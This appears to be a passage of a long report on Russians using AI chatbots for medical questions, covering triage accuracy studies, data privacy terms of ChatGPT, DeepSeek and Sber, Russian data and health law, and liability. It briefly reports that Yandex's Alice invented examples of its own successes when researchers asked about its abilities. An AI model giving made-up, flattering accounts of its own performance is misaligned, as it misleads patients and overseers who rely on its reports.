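A more worrying result concerned suicidal thoughts, for which ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line's number. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared all 16 times when the message described only how the patient felt. It never appeared when the researchers added normal blood results, which have no bearing on the danger.

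### OpenAI's reply and the repeat of the test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company told Medical Economics that people are meant to answer follow-up questions in ChatGPT Health, not get a verdict from one message. It added that the product was available to only a limited number of users while work on its safety continued. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, too easy, because patients leave out more than doctors do when describing a case.

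Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested part of this dispute. They couldn't get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they put the same 60 descriptions to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also rewrote the descriptions in a patient's words and let the models answer either with a letter for one of the four levels or in ordinary prose. For the four descriptions behind the 52% figure, under-triage varied a great deal:

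| Description | Type of answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, in the original format | 17% |
| Original wording | Prose | 35% |
| Patient's wording | Prose | 50% |
| Patient's wording | Letter | 21% |

The two language models that graded the answers had put all of the "failures" in patient-style prose in the 24–48 hour category. For ketoacidosis, the models giving advice typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones (acids the body makes when it burns fat), be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or the patient couldn't check. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered 20 of 23 safe and doubted that the asthma case had to count as an emergency.

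This weakens the 52% figure considerably, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the researchers tested different models and left out the variations with reassuring relatives. The advice may also be riskier in practice than it looks to a doctor. "Be seen today, and go to emergency if your ketones are high" leaves the patient with several decisions, and the Oxford participants often failed to pick up even the name of an illness from a conversation. Such advice is also hard to follow where the first free GP appointment is tomorrow.

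About 60% of the prose answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a question. Neither team let the conversation continue. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important experiment still missing is a test with scripted replies.

### Newer models and symptom checkers

More recent models have done better on emergencies, but they aren't equally good. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 understated how urgently the patient needed care in 4.7% of its answers, Gemini in 9.3% and Grok in 13.3%. All three did worse in high-risk cases, where the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.

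In Brown (2025), *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies, while NHS 111, the British health service's online checker, missed one. But NHS 111 got all five non-emergencies right, while the chatbots sometimes recommended emergency care for a kidney infection that didn't need it. The test is too small to settle much, because a chatbot that missed one emergency in four would still catch all five about a quarter of the time.

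Kurier's *ChatGPT als Arzt?* (2026) reports that the German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest described typical symptoms to five chatbots. ChatGPT did best, but the testers concluded that people shouldn't rely on the answers.

Very few studies follow what people do after getting the advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, found ten studies on symptom assessment and self-care, and most relied on what people said about their use or intentions. One exception, by Cotte and colleagues, looked at both the care people intended to seek and the care they got after using an AI symptom-assessment platform. Users became less uncertain and sought more appropriate care, according to Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*. This result may not apply to a general chatbot, which isn't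 designed for assessing symptoms and lets the user lead.

### Tests in Russian

The most useful Russian test used real patients' questions. For *Hallucinations of large language models in clinical urology* (2026), Igor Shaderkin and V. A. Shaderkina took 120 questions from a urologist's online consultations, kept the patients' wording, and gave them to 18 models in April 2026. The models included DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, but not GigaChat or Alice. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the 18, compared the answers with the urologist's own. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, scoring 4.09 out of 5. The two DeepSeek models belonged to groups that scored about as well as the most expensive models, while small models averaged 2.52.

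The evaluation counted between 0.85 and 3.09 safety problems per case, depending on the model. These counts may be less alarming than they sound, because a problem meant any dangerous recommendation that wasn't in the urologist's answer, and another model judged which recommendations were dangerous. All the models scored above 4 for empathy, including the inaccurate ones, so a patient who judges an answer by its tone would have trouble telling good advice from bad.

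In a second part of the study, 17 models answered 28 narrow questions about things like doses and thresholds. On average, they reproduced only 35.5% of the 115 facts the researchers were looking for. Omissions made up 65% of the results and wrong numbers 1.8%. An international project called NOHARM also found that most errors (76.6%) were omissions, such as not asking about a symptom or not ordering a test, according to ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions*. An omission is also harder for a patient to notice than a wrong number, because there is nothing on the screen to check.

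The Russian researchers built a system that searches a medical library before answering, and it scored 4.83 points, more than any other model. The comparison favours this system because the researchers took the 115 facts from its library and graded its answers on a different scale, as documents for doctors.

The evidence on Russian models is more limited. *GigaChat AI assistant achieves 93% accuracy in medical diagnoses* (Salmon, 2025) reports that SberZdorovye's assistant, which runs on GigaChat, correctly diagnosed 93% of 30 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. With 28 of 30 correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 98%. Doctors had already selected the important details when they wrote up these cases, and the model's training data may have included them. The result is similar to the 95% that the Oxford models achieved when tested without human users.

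In *The Era of AI in Cardiology* (2026), the Russian cardiology specialists Ratova, Khaisheva and Rodionova report asking GigaChat and Alice about the chatbots' abilities, putting each question three times. GigaChat first answered that it was not a medical device and did not diagnose, but by the third attempt it said it could perform a list of tasks in cardiology. Alice invented examples of its own successes. Both kept repeating that they don't replace a doctor. The researchers didn't check any diagnoses, and a chatbot's description of itself is poor evidence of its accuracy. But the invented successes clearly show that Alice, the chatbot Russians use most, can make up facts.

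Asking in Russian may not make the advice much worse. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), DeepSeek R1 scored between 86% and 90% on medical questions in English, Chinese, German and five other widely used languages, but only 65% in Wolof, a West African language with little text online. Russian wasn't among the twelve languages compared, but so much Russian text is available for training that its score would probably be closer to German's than to Wolof's. Sber's laboratory published a Russian medical test, *RuMedBench* (Blinov, Reshetnikova and colleagues, 2022), but it covers tasks such as classifying medical texts rather than advising patients.

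Russians may also have seen the much worse figure in the Gaidar Institute's *General-purpose chatbots are wrong 80% of the time when making diagnoses* (2026), whose title comes from a statement by experts at that Moscow economics institute. Google's two studies, with real patients, found far fewer errors, but both used chatbots set up to take a medical history. An 80% error rate is more likely if a chatbot gets an incomplete description and anything short of the exact diagnosis counts as wrong.

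### Which tasks the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for using a chatbot to prepare for a doctor's visit. In the Boston study, doctors found AMIE's summaries useful and felt better prepared, although 16 of the 60 who returned the questionnaire hadn't had a chance to read them. The chatbot doesn't have to be right for this to work, because the doctor can still ask more questions and order tests.

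The evidence on how well chatbots explain test results is more indirect. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, lists summarising results among the uses of these tools and contrasts these uses with ChatGPT Health's poor triage. ChatGPT Health was also more accurate overall when given measurements, with the share of correct answers rising from 55% to 78%. But most of the gain came from recognising that healthy people could stay at home. In the emergencies, measurements didn't help, and normal blood results made the crisis banner disappear. A chatbot may correctly explain what ferritin is but wrongly conclude from a normal value that the patient is fine.

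ChatGPT Health didn't send anyone with a trivial complaint to an emergency department, so anyone it tells to go there has good reason to go. Advice to wait deserves less trust, especially if the symptoms are getting worse, as in the asthma case. Newer models miss fewer emergencies, but even the best of the three models in the respiratory test rated 8% of high-risk cases as less urgent than they were.

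A single answer is most likely to mislead when it names a disease. AMIE's first suggestion was wrong in 44% of cases even after a full interview, while its whole list missed the final diagnosis in only 10%. A list of possibilities can therefore be useful to someone who takes it to a doctor, but its first entry is not a sound basis for choosing a treatment. To get closer to the better results, people at home can try telling the chatbot to ask all its questions before it suggests anything. Breda and colleagues tested instructions that researchers had written, so it is still unknown how well this works when patients do it themselves.

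## What happens to the medical details people type in?

A chatbot company normally keeps a medical question, along with any photograph, until the user deletes the chat. It may also use the conversation to train later models unless the user opts out. Oseevsky had a point about foreign models, since millions of Russians use foreign chatbots every week and can do little if a foreign company misuses their data. More Russians use Russian chatbots. Courts can more easily take action against a Russian company, but the security services can also get its data more easily.

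### From the phone to the server

Suppose a woman photographs her blood test results and asks a chatbot why her ferritin is low. The page also shows her full name, her date of birth, the laboratory and an order number. The app sends the entire picture, so the model can read her name as well as the ferritin value. Yandex's Alice can also analyse images, according to its App Store description.

The app encrypts the picture before sending it, so her mobile operator can see which service she is contacting but not what she sends. The company's server then decrypts the picture so that the model can process it. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) also automatically collects IP addresses, device identifiers and cookies. Even if she had covered her name, the company could link the picture to her account, and usually to a phone number or email address.

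When someone uses ChatGPT, OpenAI stores the conversation on its own and its suppliers' systems in the US and around the world. Authorised employees and contractors may read it to investigate abuse or a security incident, help the user with a problem, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. OpenAI logs this access and asks people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review or use.

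OpenAI's general privacy policy (2026) allows it to train models on what users provide unless they opt out. A model trained on a chat would have no copy of an uploaded photograph to look up. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, but they are unlikely to repeat a single blood test. A more realistic concern is that the people who prepare the data could see medical details, because OpenAI may send parts of conversations to contractors for labelling.

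When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, except for content it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the user's account, and anything it must keep for security or legal reasons. In May 2025, for example, an American court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted. That duty lasted until late September. Deleting a chat also can't undo training that has already happened.

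ChatGPT may separately save a fact from the conversation, such as her iron deficiency, to personalise later answers. To remove that fact, she has to delete the saved memory as well as the chat. A "temporary chat" creates no memories and doesn't appear in her history. OpenAI doesn't train on it, though the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

### ChatGPT's health feature

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health with stronger promises, including "purpose-built encryption and isolation" for health conversations, as quoted by the cybersecurity news site The Record. *What is ChatGPT Health* (2026), an early OpenAI help page, said that health chats, memories and files would stay separate from the rest of ChatGPT and that the company would not train its models on them.

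OpenAI has since removed much of this separation. *Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says that people who connect their medical records can ask about them anywhere in ChatGPT, and that conversations using the records can create memories for other chats. In the same document, OpenAI still promises not to train on those conversations, whatever the user's settings. But its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, says that the company won't train on the records themselves but may train on conversations that refer to them, depending on the user's settings.

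If a connected medical record lists a ferritin level of 8 and ChatGPT explains what 8 means, the number is now in the conversation too. OpenAI won't train on the copy in the record but may train on the one in the conversation. Where the two pages conflict, a careful user would rely on the weaker promise and turn off model training.

Health is available only in the United States, so its better terms wouldn't cover a blood test sent from Russia. OpenAI also changed its promises about some of the most sensitive data it holds within a year of the launch, which is a reason to check the current terms before uploading anything.

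### DeepSeek and the Russian chatbots

DeepSeek asks users not to provide health data because it didn't design its services to process such information. If someone sends a blood test anyway, DeepSeek stores it in China for as long as that person has an account, although users can delete their chat history. It may share the data with other companies in its group, which help train its models, and with police or other public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary.

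DeepSeek trains on conversations by default but lets users opt out, as Martisiute (2026) explains in *DeepSeek Privacy Settings Guide*. The setting is called "Improve the model for everyone". *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data*, a post on a personal blog, quotes DeepSeek's terms as allowing this use only after encryption and strict removal of identifying details. Removing a patient's name from a photographed form is harder than removing an account name, because the patient's name is part of the picture.

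Sber's user agreement for Smart Search, a service that can pass questions to GigaChat, goes further than DeepSeek's policy by forbidding users to enter any personal data about themselves or others, including information about health and medical secrets. Sber promises reasonable measures to keep data confidential, but the agreement sets no storage period and has no rules on training or deletion. Users must also accept GigaChat's separate terms.

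SberZdorovye, meanwhile, encourages people to describe their symptoms to an assistant that runs on GigaChat. Entering blood test results can therefore break the rules of one Sber service even though another requests them. GigaChat can also remember facts about users, such as their profession and habits, between conversations, according to www1.ru's *GigaChat Started Remembering Users* (2026).

*Russian Business Overpays for Neural Networks up to Nine Times* (rb.ru, 2026) reports that Russian AI providers don't guarantee in their public contracts, even to paying businesses, that they won't store questions and answers. Someone who uses Alice for free should assume that Yandex keeps the conversation unless it clearly promises otherwise.

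| | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Sber's Smart Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health details | OpenAI advises against entering anything users don't want reviewed | DeepSeek asks users not to provide them | Sber forbids them |
| Place of storage | US and other countries | China | Not in the agreement, but Russian law requires a database in Russia |
| Storage period | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | While the account exists, unless the user deletes the chat | Not in the agreement |
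| Training | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | Not in the agreement |

### Which chatbots do Russians use?

Alice is by far the most popular AI service in Russia. *Russia's Neural Network Audience Has Doubled in a Year* (rb.ru, 2026) reports that AI services reached 55% of Russians over 12 in September 2026, and that Alice had an audience of 59 million. Since 55% of that age group is roughly 70 million people, more than four in five AI users used Alice that month.

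The research company Mediascope put AI's monthly reach in Russia at 26% in October 2025, as www1.ru reported in *Almost a third of Russians use AI at least once a month* (2025). Monthly use was then 52% among teenagers but only 9% among people over 65. Older Russians, who tend to have the longest medical histories, were therefore the least likely to share them with a chatbot, though this may have changed as the audience later doubled.

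Many people use a foreign service alongside or instead of Alice. Almost 50 million Russians use AI every week, and Russian services account for 63% of that audience, according to Sostav.ru's *Almost 50 Million Russians Use Neural Networks Every Week* (2026). If foreign services account for the rest, they have about 18 million weekly users. Beeline's figures for early 2026 suggest a similar foreign share.

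Oseevsky was therefore fair to say "many", though a listener could wrongly conclude that most Russians who ask AI about their health use a foreign service. None of these figures covers health questions separately. The foreign share could be higher for questions about blood tests, because VTsIOM found that people often choose DeepSeek to explain difficult subjects.

Oseevsky also spoke of foreign *models*, but where a model was developed doesn't determine where the data goes. Some developers publish their models, so anyone can run them on their own computers. Meduza reported in *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) that business customers of Yandex's cloud platform use such models heavily. In the first half of the year, Yandex's own models processed 54% of the text on the platform, the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek almost 35%, and a model from OpenAI another 7.5%. A Russian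 clinic could build a chatbot on Qwen this way without sending any questions to China.

### VPNs and resellers

OpenAI doesn't officially serve Russia. Ivan Kopylov, a technical manager at the Russian AI company MWS AI, said in October that OpenAI and Anthropic, the American maker of the chatbot Claude, ban access from Russia but don't always enforce the ban carefully, according to Vadim Verpeta's *MWS AI Says Russians Could Be Completely Blocked from ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), on Vesti. He thought they might block Russians completely after going public. MWS AI develops its own models and would benefit from a complete block.

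Russia can cut off access from its side too. On 6 and 7 September users in 27 regions complained that they couldn't open ChatGPT, and The Moscow Times said the authorities might have begun to block it. BFM.ru's *ChatGPT's Website Stopped Opening in Russia* (2026) reports that access returned a few hours later, and that connections had broken off before they reached OpenAI's servers, which suggests a fault or a block along the way rather than a decision by the company.

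DeepSeek is much easier to access. Nasha Niva, a Belarusian news site, describes it as the only chatbot popular both in the West and in Russia and China, where sanctions and censorship limit the use of American services.

People who can't reach ChatGPT directly often use a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. The VPN company can see that they are visiting ChatGPT, but the app's encryption hides any blood test results they type in. Resellers, which accept Russian bank cards and pass customers' questions on to a foreign model, are riskier for privacy because they have to be able to read the questions.

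One such service, POINTGPT, offers a chatbot inside the messaging app Telegram. Its privacy policy names a Russian sole trader as the operator responsible for users' personal data. Blood test results sent to a bot like this go through Telegram and the trader's system, and then presumably to an AI company. The user has to trust all three, and the trader, as the smallest, may have the least money to spend on security.

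### What Russian law protects

Russia's main privacy law, Federal Law 152-FZ of 2006, puts health information in a special category, along with political views, religion and intimate life. A company may process it only in certain cases and usually needs written consent, signed on paper or electronically, that includes the person's address and passport details. Medical professionals who have a duty of secrecy can process the information for treatment without this form. Since September 2025, companies have also had to ask for consent separately from any other agreement.

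Ticking a box when registering for a chatbot falls well short of written consent. This may be why Sber forbids users to enter health details in Smart Search, since it can then argue that it never meant to collect them. A court might not accept that argument, because Sber must know that people ask health questions anyway.

Since 2015 the law has also required companies to store Russian citizens' personal data in databases in Russia, a rule known as data localisation. Some companies took this to mean they could collect data abroad as long as they also kept a copy in Russia. An amendment that took effect on 1 July 2025 ruled this out by prohibiting, with a few exceptions, the use of foreign databases when collecting the data. Companies may still send the data abroad afterwards.

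Before sending data abroad, a company must notify Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator. It can then start sending data to countries the regulator lists as having adequate protection, but for other countries it must wait while the regulator considers the notice. The list includes China but not the United States. DeepSeek gains little from China's inclusion, because it collects data directly in China and the localisation rule requires the first database to be in Russia.

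### Where medical secrecy ends

Medical secrecy comes from a different law, Federal Law 323-FZ of 2011. It covers the fact that someone sought medical care, the diagnosis, and anything else staff learn during examination and treatment. People who learn these things through their work or training may not disclose them without the patient's consent, except in cases the law lists, such as a request from investigators or a court.

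The laboratory that tested the woman's blood has to keep her results secret, but she can show them to anyone. If she sends a photograph of them to a chatbot, the laboratory is responsible only for its own copy. An ordinary chatbot company doesn't treat her, so it has no duty of medical secrecy. A Russian company still has to obey the personal data law, 152-FZ, which gives her the right to find out what data it holds about her and, in some cases, to demand that it delete the data.

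A doctor who uploads the same page to a chatbot with the patient's name on it could breach medical secrecy, because the doctor learned the results at work. This probably happens, since some Russian doctors use a VPN to reach AI services. They can avoid the problem by removing everything that identifies the patient.

### What can Russia enforce abroad?

Formally, 152-FZ has also applied since September 2022 to foreign companies that process Russians' data under a contract or with consent. Officials also consider whether a foreign website targets Russia, for example with a Russian-language version or prices in roubles, when they judge whether the localisation rule covers it. OpenAI could argue that it doesn't target Russia because it doesn't allow access from there, but DeepSeek would find it harder to make that argument.

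A court can fine a company between 1 million and 6 million roubles for breaking the localisation rule, and up to 18 million for a repeat offence. At the central bank's exchange rate in early September, the highest fine was about $210,000. A large AI company could easily afford this, and one with no office or bank account in Russia could refuse to pay.

The regulator can then have the service blocked, as it did with LinkedIn in 2016. Blocking stops people from sending new information, but what they already sent stays on the foreign server. It may also make it harder to delete an uploaded blood test, because the user would first need a VPN to get back into their account.

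Users can ask OpenAI to delete their data through an online form, and DeepSeek by email, but DeepSeek warns that users' rights depend on where they live. It has appointed a representative for complaints in the European Union and Britain, and mentions none for Russia. If the company refuses, a Russian user can sue in Russia, but no treaty requires American courts to enforce the judgment. Russia and China have a treaty on legal assistance, so a judgment against DeepSeek might be more likely to be enforced, though this would take a second case in a Chinese court.

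The European Union has also struggled to enforce its rules on DeepSeek. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* explains that European users' data goes straight to China without passing through a European branch. Regulators therefore have no local company to inspect. Russia has a much smaller market than the EU, which has about 450 million residents, so it is unlikely to do better by imposing fines.

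### Leaks abroad and at home

In July 2026 people found DeepSeek conversations through Google. The business newspaper RBC looked at several hundred, and in one a user asked whether trouble sleeping was a reason to see a psychiatrist, according to CNews' *DeepSeek Users' Chats Became Publicly Accessible* (2026). Readers could see the names of uploaded documents but couldn't download them, and nobody could get into an account or read its private history.

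Users had shared these conversations by creating a link, and DeepSeek's policy warns that outsiders may collect shared chats if someone publishes them. CNews calls their exposure a leak and blames how DeepSeek's programmers set access rights. People who send a link to a friend seldom expect strangers to find it through Google, so DeepSeek could have done more to prevent this, but it didn't expose people who never used the sharing button. The same thing happened to shared ChatGPT conversations in 2025.

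An earlier lapse at DeepSeek was more serious. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found one of its databases open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including chats that users had done nothing to make public. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

The best-known Russian case involved the kind of document the woman photographed. In 2022 hackers offered for sale the customer database of Gemotest, a large chain of medical laboratories. It had about 31 million rows, with names, dates of birth and contact details. A second database covered customers' orders. A court fined Gemotest 60,000 roubles.

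Higher fines took effect in Russia on 30 May 2025. A company that lets health data leak now faces a fine of 10 million to 15 million roubles for a first offence, at least 160 times what Gemotest paid. A repeat offence carries a fine of 1% to 3% of annual revenue, up to 500 million roubles. This gives Russian companies a much stronger reason to protect the data, although the money goes to the state, not the patients.

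Medical data can also leak from laboratories, as it did from the Russian company Gemotest. A Russian who avoids ChatGPT and DeepSeek for privacy still has records in clinics and laboratories, and those are usually more complete than anything people type into a chat. Using a chatbot creates another record, which may include worries the person has never mentioned to a doctor.

### Sovereignty or surveillance?

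People who prefer Russian services on grounds of sovereignty argue that another state shouldn't control citizens' health data. Medvedev's claim that Western AI companies carry out their governments' policies is part of this argument. The argument is most convincing for officials, soldiers and engineers at defence plants, whose illnesses could interest a foreign intelligence service. Everyone else also lacks a practical remedy abroad.

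The argument also has an economic version. *Restricting Data for Russian Models Will Cost Them Their Competitive Advantage* (CNews, 2026), about work at ITMO University in St Petersburg, reports that Russian models do better than foreign ones at some tasks that depend on particular knowledge. If Russians ask foreign services their questions, Russian developers get less data to help them keep that lead. Developers therefore have a good reason to want the data, though a patient might not consider that a reason to provide it.

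In November, the Interior Ministry's department for crime involving information technology said that ChatGPT secretly saves personal details and builds a "digital dossier" on each user, according to RAPSI's *ChatGPT Secretly Collects a Digital Dossier on Users* (2026). BFM.ru's *Interior Ministry Warns That ChatGPT Collects a Digital Dossier on Its Users* (2026) reports that the ministry was relying on an international study.

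"Secretly" is too strong, because OpenAI openly describes the memory function and lets people turn it off, though many may never look at that setting. Industry experts told BFM.ru that all search platforms and services use similar methods. GigaChat's memory stores much the same information, so the ministry's warning is a reason to be careful with all chatbots, including Russian ones.

People who worry about surveillance point out that American and Chinese officials have little power over someone living in Saratov, while Russian investigators can summon, search and arrest them. Some medical questions are dangerous mainly if Russian authorities see them, such as how an army medical board will assess a man's back or what effects an illegal drug has. A question about preventing HIV may suggest that a man is gay, and in 2023 Russia's Supreme Court banned what it called the "international LGBT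 movement" as extremist.

Russian law gives the security services broad access to online communication. Under rules adopted in 2016, companies on a state register must store their users' messages and provide them to the authorities. Yandex's email and file storage services are on that register, and the authorities can add others. Investigators can also demand data from a company as part of a criminal case. Storing conversations in Russia makes such demands easier to enforce.

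This argument has limits too. Most questions about ferritin or a sore throat wouldn't interest an investigator, and the law already lets the state obtain medical records from clinics in some cases. Storing data abroad doesn't guarantee safety either, since police can read a ChatGPT conversation on a seized phone.

On 3 August 2026, Russia's Big Data Association, whose members include Yandex, Sber and Rostelecom, asked the digital development ministry to let companies process personal data for AI without people's consent, Antipov (2026) reports in *Yandex, Sber and VK Want to Train AI on Your Data*. Oseevsky of Rostelecom voiced his worry about foreign models nine days later.

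Under the association's conditions, companies would have to use special techniques that make it very hard to identify anyone, and only Russian companies could process the data, in Russia, for AI. The chance of identifying a person would have to be zero or a small fraction of a percent. If it were 0.1% and the data covered all 59 million users of Alice, companies could still identify about 59,000 of them.

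The request concerns personal data in general, but Antipov says medical statistics are among the data developers value most. If the government agrees, Russians who use domestic services will lose some of their control over how companies use their data. They can at least turn off training on their data in the settings of ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

The choice between foreign and Russian services therefore depends on the question and who is asking it. A Russian army officer has good reason to avoid a foreign chatbot, but a domestic one is riskier for someone whose question could get them into trouble with the Russian police. For an ordinary blood test, what the user includes in the picture probably matters more than the country it goes to.

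### What can a user leave out?

A chatbot can explain the woman's ferritin without her name, address, insurance number, laboratory order number, or the report's barcode or QR code. On some reports, the code leads to the full results online. Typing in the relevant values is safest. If there are too many, she can crop the photograph or cover the personal details with a solid block, then send a screenshot of the edited picture. Blurring is less reliable because it sometimes leaves text readable.

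A date of birth identifies people far better than an age. A town of 100,000 has roughly 600 women of any given age, but only one or two with any given date of birth. For an adult, age is just as useful medically. A user can also leave out test dates if she gives the interval between tests, for instance by writing that the second came three months after the first.

She should keep the medical details, because incomplete descriptions were one of the main reasons for poor advice in the Oxford experiment. For a blood test these include:

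- age and sex;
- the value, its unit and the laboratory's normal range;
- symptoms and how long they have lasted;
- medicines and supplements;
- pregnancy and any long-term illness.

Removing her name doesn't make her anonymous. Moscow 24's *Interior Ministry Warns of the Danger of Using Data in ChatGPT* (2026) reports the ministry's warning that even a pseudonym doesn't guarantee anonymity. The warning is right, because the company still has her account details and IP address, and her other chats may mention her job or her children's school. But removing her name does make it much harder for a colleague who sees the conversation on her screen, or a stranger who finds it in a leaked file, to work out whose blood was tested.

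She can also use a temporary chat where the service offers one, turn off training and memory, and avoid creating a link to the conversation. IT expert Zykov pointed out in a Moscow 24 report (2026) that chatbots can keep questions and documents on their servers, where the user no longer controls them. Removing the name before sending the picture is therefore better than relying on deleting it later.

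## Who is responsible when the advice is wrong?

People who follow a chatbot's bad medical advice at home will usually bear the consequences themselves. Russian law holds doctors and hospitals responsible for the care they give, and developers must register software meant for diagnosis, but neither rule covers a general chatbot. An injured user could still sue the developer under the Civil Code or consumer law, and would have the best chance of winning against a paid service that advertises medical advice. The AI law that Putin signed in July 2026 doesn't settle the matter, because its drafters removed the liability rules.

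### Who may make a diagnosis?

Under Federal Law 323-FZ, Russia's main health care law, the attending doctor makes the diagnosis, which must be based on a comprehensive examination of the patient. A paramedic or midwife can sometimes take the doctor's place, but a computer program can't.

A chatbot's answer that a man has acid reflux is not a legal diagnosis, even if it is correct. He can't use it to get sick leave or a prescription. He breaks no rule by asking, because the law regulates people who provide medical care, not what patients believe about their own illnesses.

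Doctors who work online face limits that chatbots don't. Since 2018 the same law has allowed them to discuss symptoms with a patient remotely, assess how treatment is going and decide whether the patient needs to come in. They may adjust treatment only if they have diagnosed the patient and prescribed it in person, so they can't make a diagnosis on a first video call. A government experiment has relaxed some of these limits for participating clinics since 2023.

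A doctor on a first video call with a man who has burning stomach pain must send him for an examination, while a chatbot can name an ulcer as the cause and suggest a drug within seconds. The law treats the chatbot's answer as information, like an entry in a medical encyclopaedia. That made more sense before chatbots, which can ask users their age and comment on their blood tests.

Remote diagnosis is possible when one doctor helps another. Yuri Vasilyev, who runs Moscow's Centre for Diagnostics and Telemedicine, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that almost 700 doctors work there although it receives no patients. A local clinic takes the X-ray, and a radiologist at the centre reads it and writes the conclusion. The patient can still see a doctor at the clinic, and a named specialist is responsible for the reading.

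### When does software need registration?

The law counts special software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, treatment or monitoring the body. In 2020 Roszdravnadzor explained that, to meet this definition, the software must be meant for use in medical care and must automatically interpret data in a way that influences clinical decisions. The data must come from approved medical devices or medical staff.

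To register such a product, the manufacturer submits technical documents and the results of technical and clinical tests, and experts assess its quality, effectiveness and safety. Health ministry rules put AI software in the highest risk class for medical devices. In a clinical test of a program that looks for lung tumours, for example, researchers might run it on 100 scans with a tumour and 100 without. It might correctly flag 92 of the first group and wrongly flag 15 of the second. The experts can compare these results with what the manufacturer promises.

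Russia had registered 57 medical products that use AI by late June, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia Has Registered 57 Medical Products Using AI, Murashko Says* (2026). RIA Novosti reported a total of 60 in October, and the business newspaper Vedomosti reported 61 on 7 December. The count doesn't measure how many patients these products affect, since a single program can read scans for a whole region.

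Roszdravnadzor can also suspend a product after registering it, as it did in 2023 with Botkin.AI, a program for analysing medical images and one of the first AI products on the register. Murashko's November remark about blocking unreliable systems, which RIA Novosti also reported, referred to this kind of control.

### Why a chatbot usually escapes registration

Alice and ChatGPT answer questions about recipes, homework and tax forms as well as illness, so their developers can say that diagnosis isn't the chatbots' intended purpose. A notice that the chatbot doesn't replace a doctor supports this argument. Developers can also cite Roszdravnadzor's condition about data, because when a person describes a stomach ache at home, the data don't come from a medical device or a member of staff.

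An assistant that a health company offers specifically for symptoms is harder to classify. A regulator could argue that SberZdorovye's assistant has a medical purpose, since users mostly ask it to identify an illness. The company could reply that the assistant only informs people before they see a doctor, and that users enter the data themselves.

Photographs of laboratory results make it even harder to decide which chatbots need registration. The patient uploads the picture, but the numbers in it usually come from a registered analyser. If using data from such a device were enough to require registration, every chatbot that can read a blood test might need it. Regulators would probably start with services that advertise a medical purpose, since they would struggle to test every general chatbot for every illness.

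The usual tests would suit a chatbot poorly even if its developer agreed to them. A program that detects lung tumours has one task, while a chatbot can get a question about anything, and its developer may replace the underlying model several times a year. In the Oxford experiment, the models also did much better alone than with people using them. A chatbot for home use could therefore pass a test of the software and still work badly for its users, so a useful test would have to include ordinary people.

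### Is the person who decides always responsible?

Pavel Agiev, a lawyer quoted in Vesti's report on the Altai doctors, said that the developers of AI algorithms are not responsible for how a doctor or patient uses their product. In his view, the person who makes the decision causes the harm, so a specialist is responsible for a wrong decision whether it was based on AI, another doctor's opinion or something a neighbour said.

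Under the Civil Code, an employer pays for harm its employees cause at work, so a patient whose doctor relied on a faulty program can claim against the hospital. The patient doesn't have to find out how the program works or prove that it made a mistake. The hospital can then try to recover the money from the software's manufacturer.

Agiev's rule works out much worse for someone who asked a chatbot at home, because they made the decision that injured them and so have nobody to sue. But if the mother in Nikitsky's case had given her seven-year-old the drugs the chatbot suggested, she would have been responsible for the harm to the child, even though she was trying to help and had no training to spot the error.

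Consumer law is stricter with developers than Agiev is. The Civil Code requires a company to compensate a consumer whose health is harmed by a defect in its product or service, or by unreliable or insufficient information about it. The consumer doesn't have to prove that the company was at fault. Under the consumer protection law, a company can't defend itself by arguing that the defect was scientifically undetectable at the time. That law also voids contract terms that reduce the rights it grants, so a clause saying that the developer is never liable may have no effect.

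A clear warning gives the developer a stronger defence, because the company escapes liability if it proves that the consumer was harmed by breaking the rules for using the service. Sber, for example, forbids people to enter health information in Smart Search, so it could argue that anyone who got bad medical advice there had broken its rules. That defence would be weaker for SberZdorovye, which invites people to describe their symptoms.

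The injured user would still face serious obstacles. The consumer protection law defines a service provider as a company working under a paid contract, while most people use chatbots for free. Free users could argue that providing their data or looking at advertisements counts as payment, but a subscriber would have a simpler case. Users would also have to show that a wrong answer was a defect. Developers warn that their models make mistakes, so a court might conclude that users should expect occasional errors. A judgment against a foreign company could also be hard to enforce.

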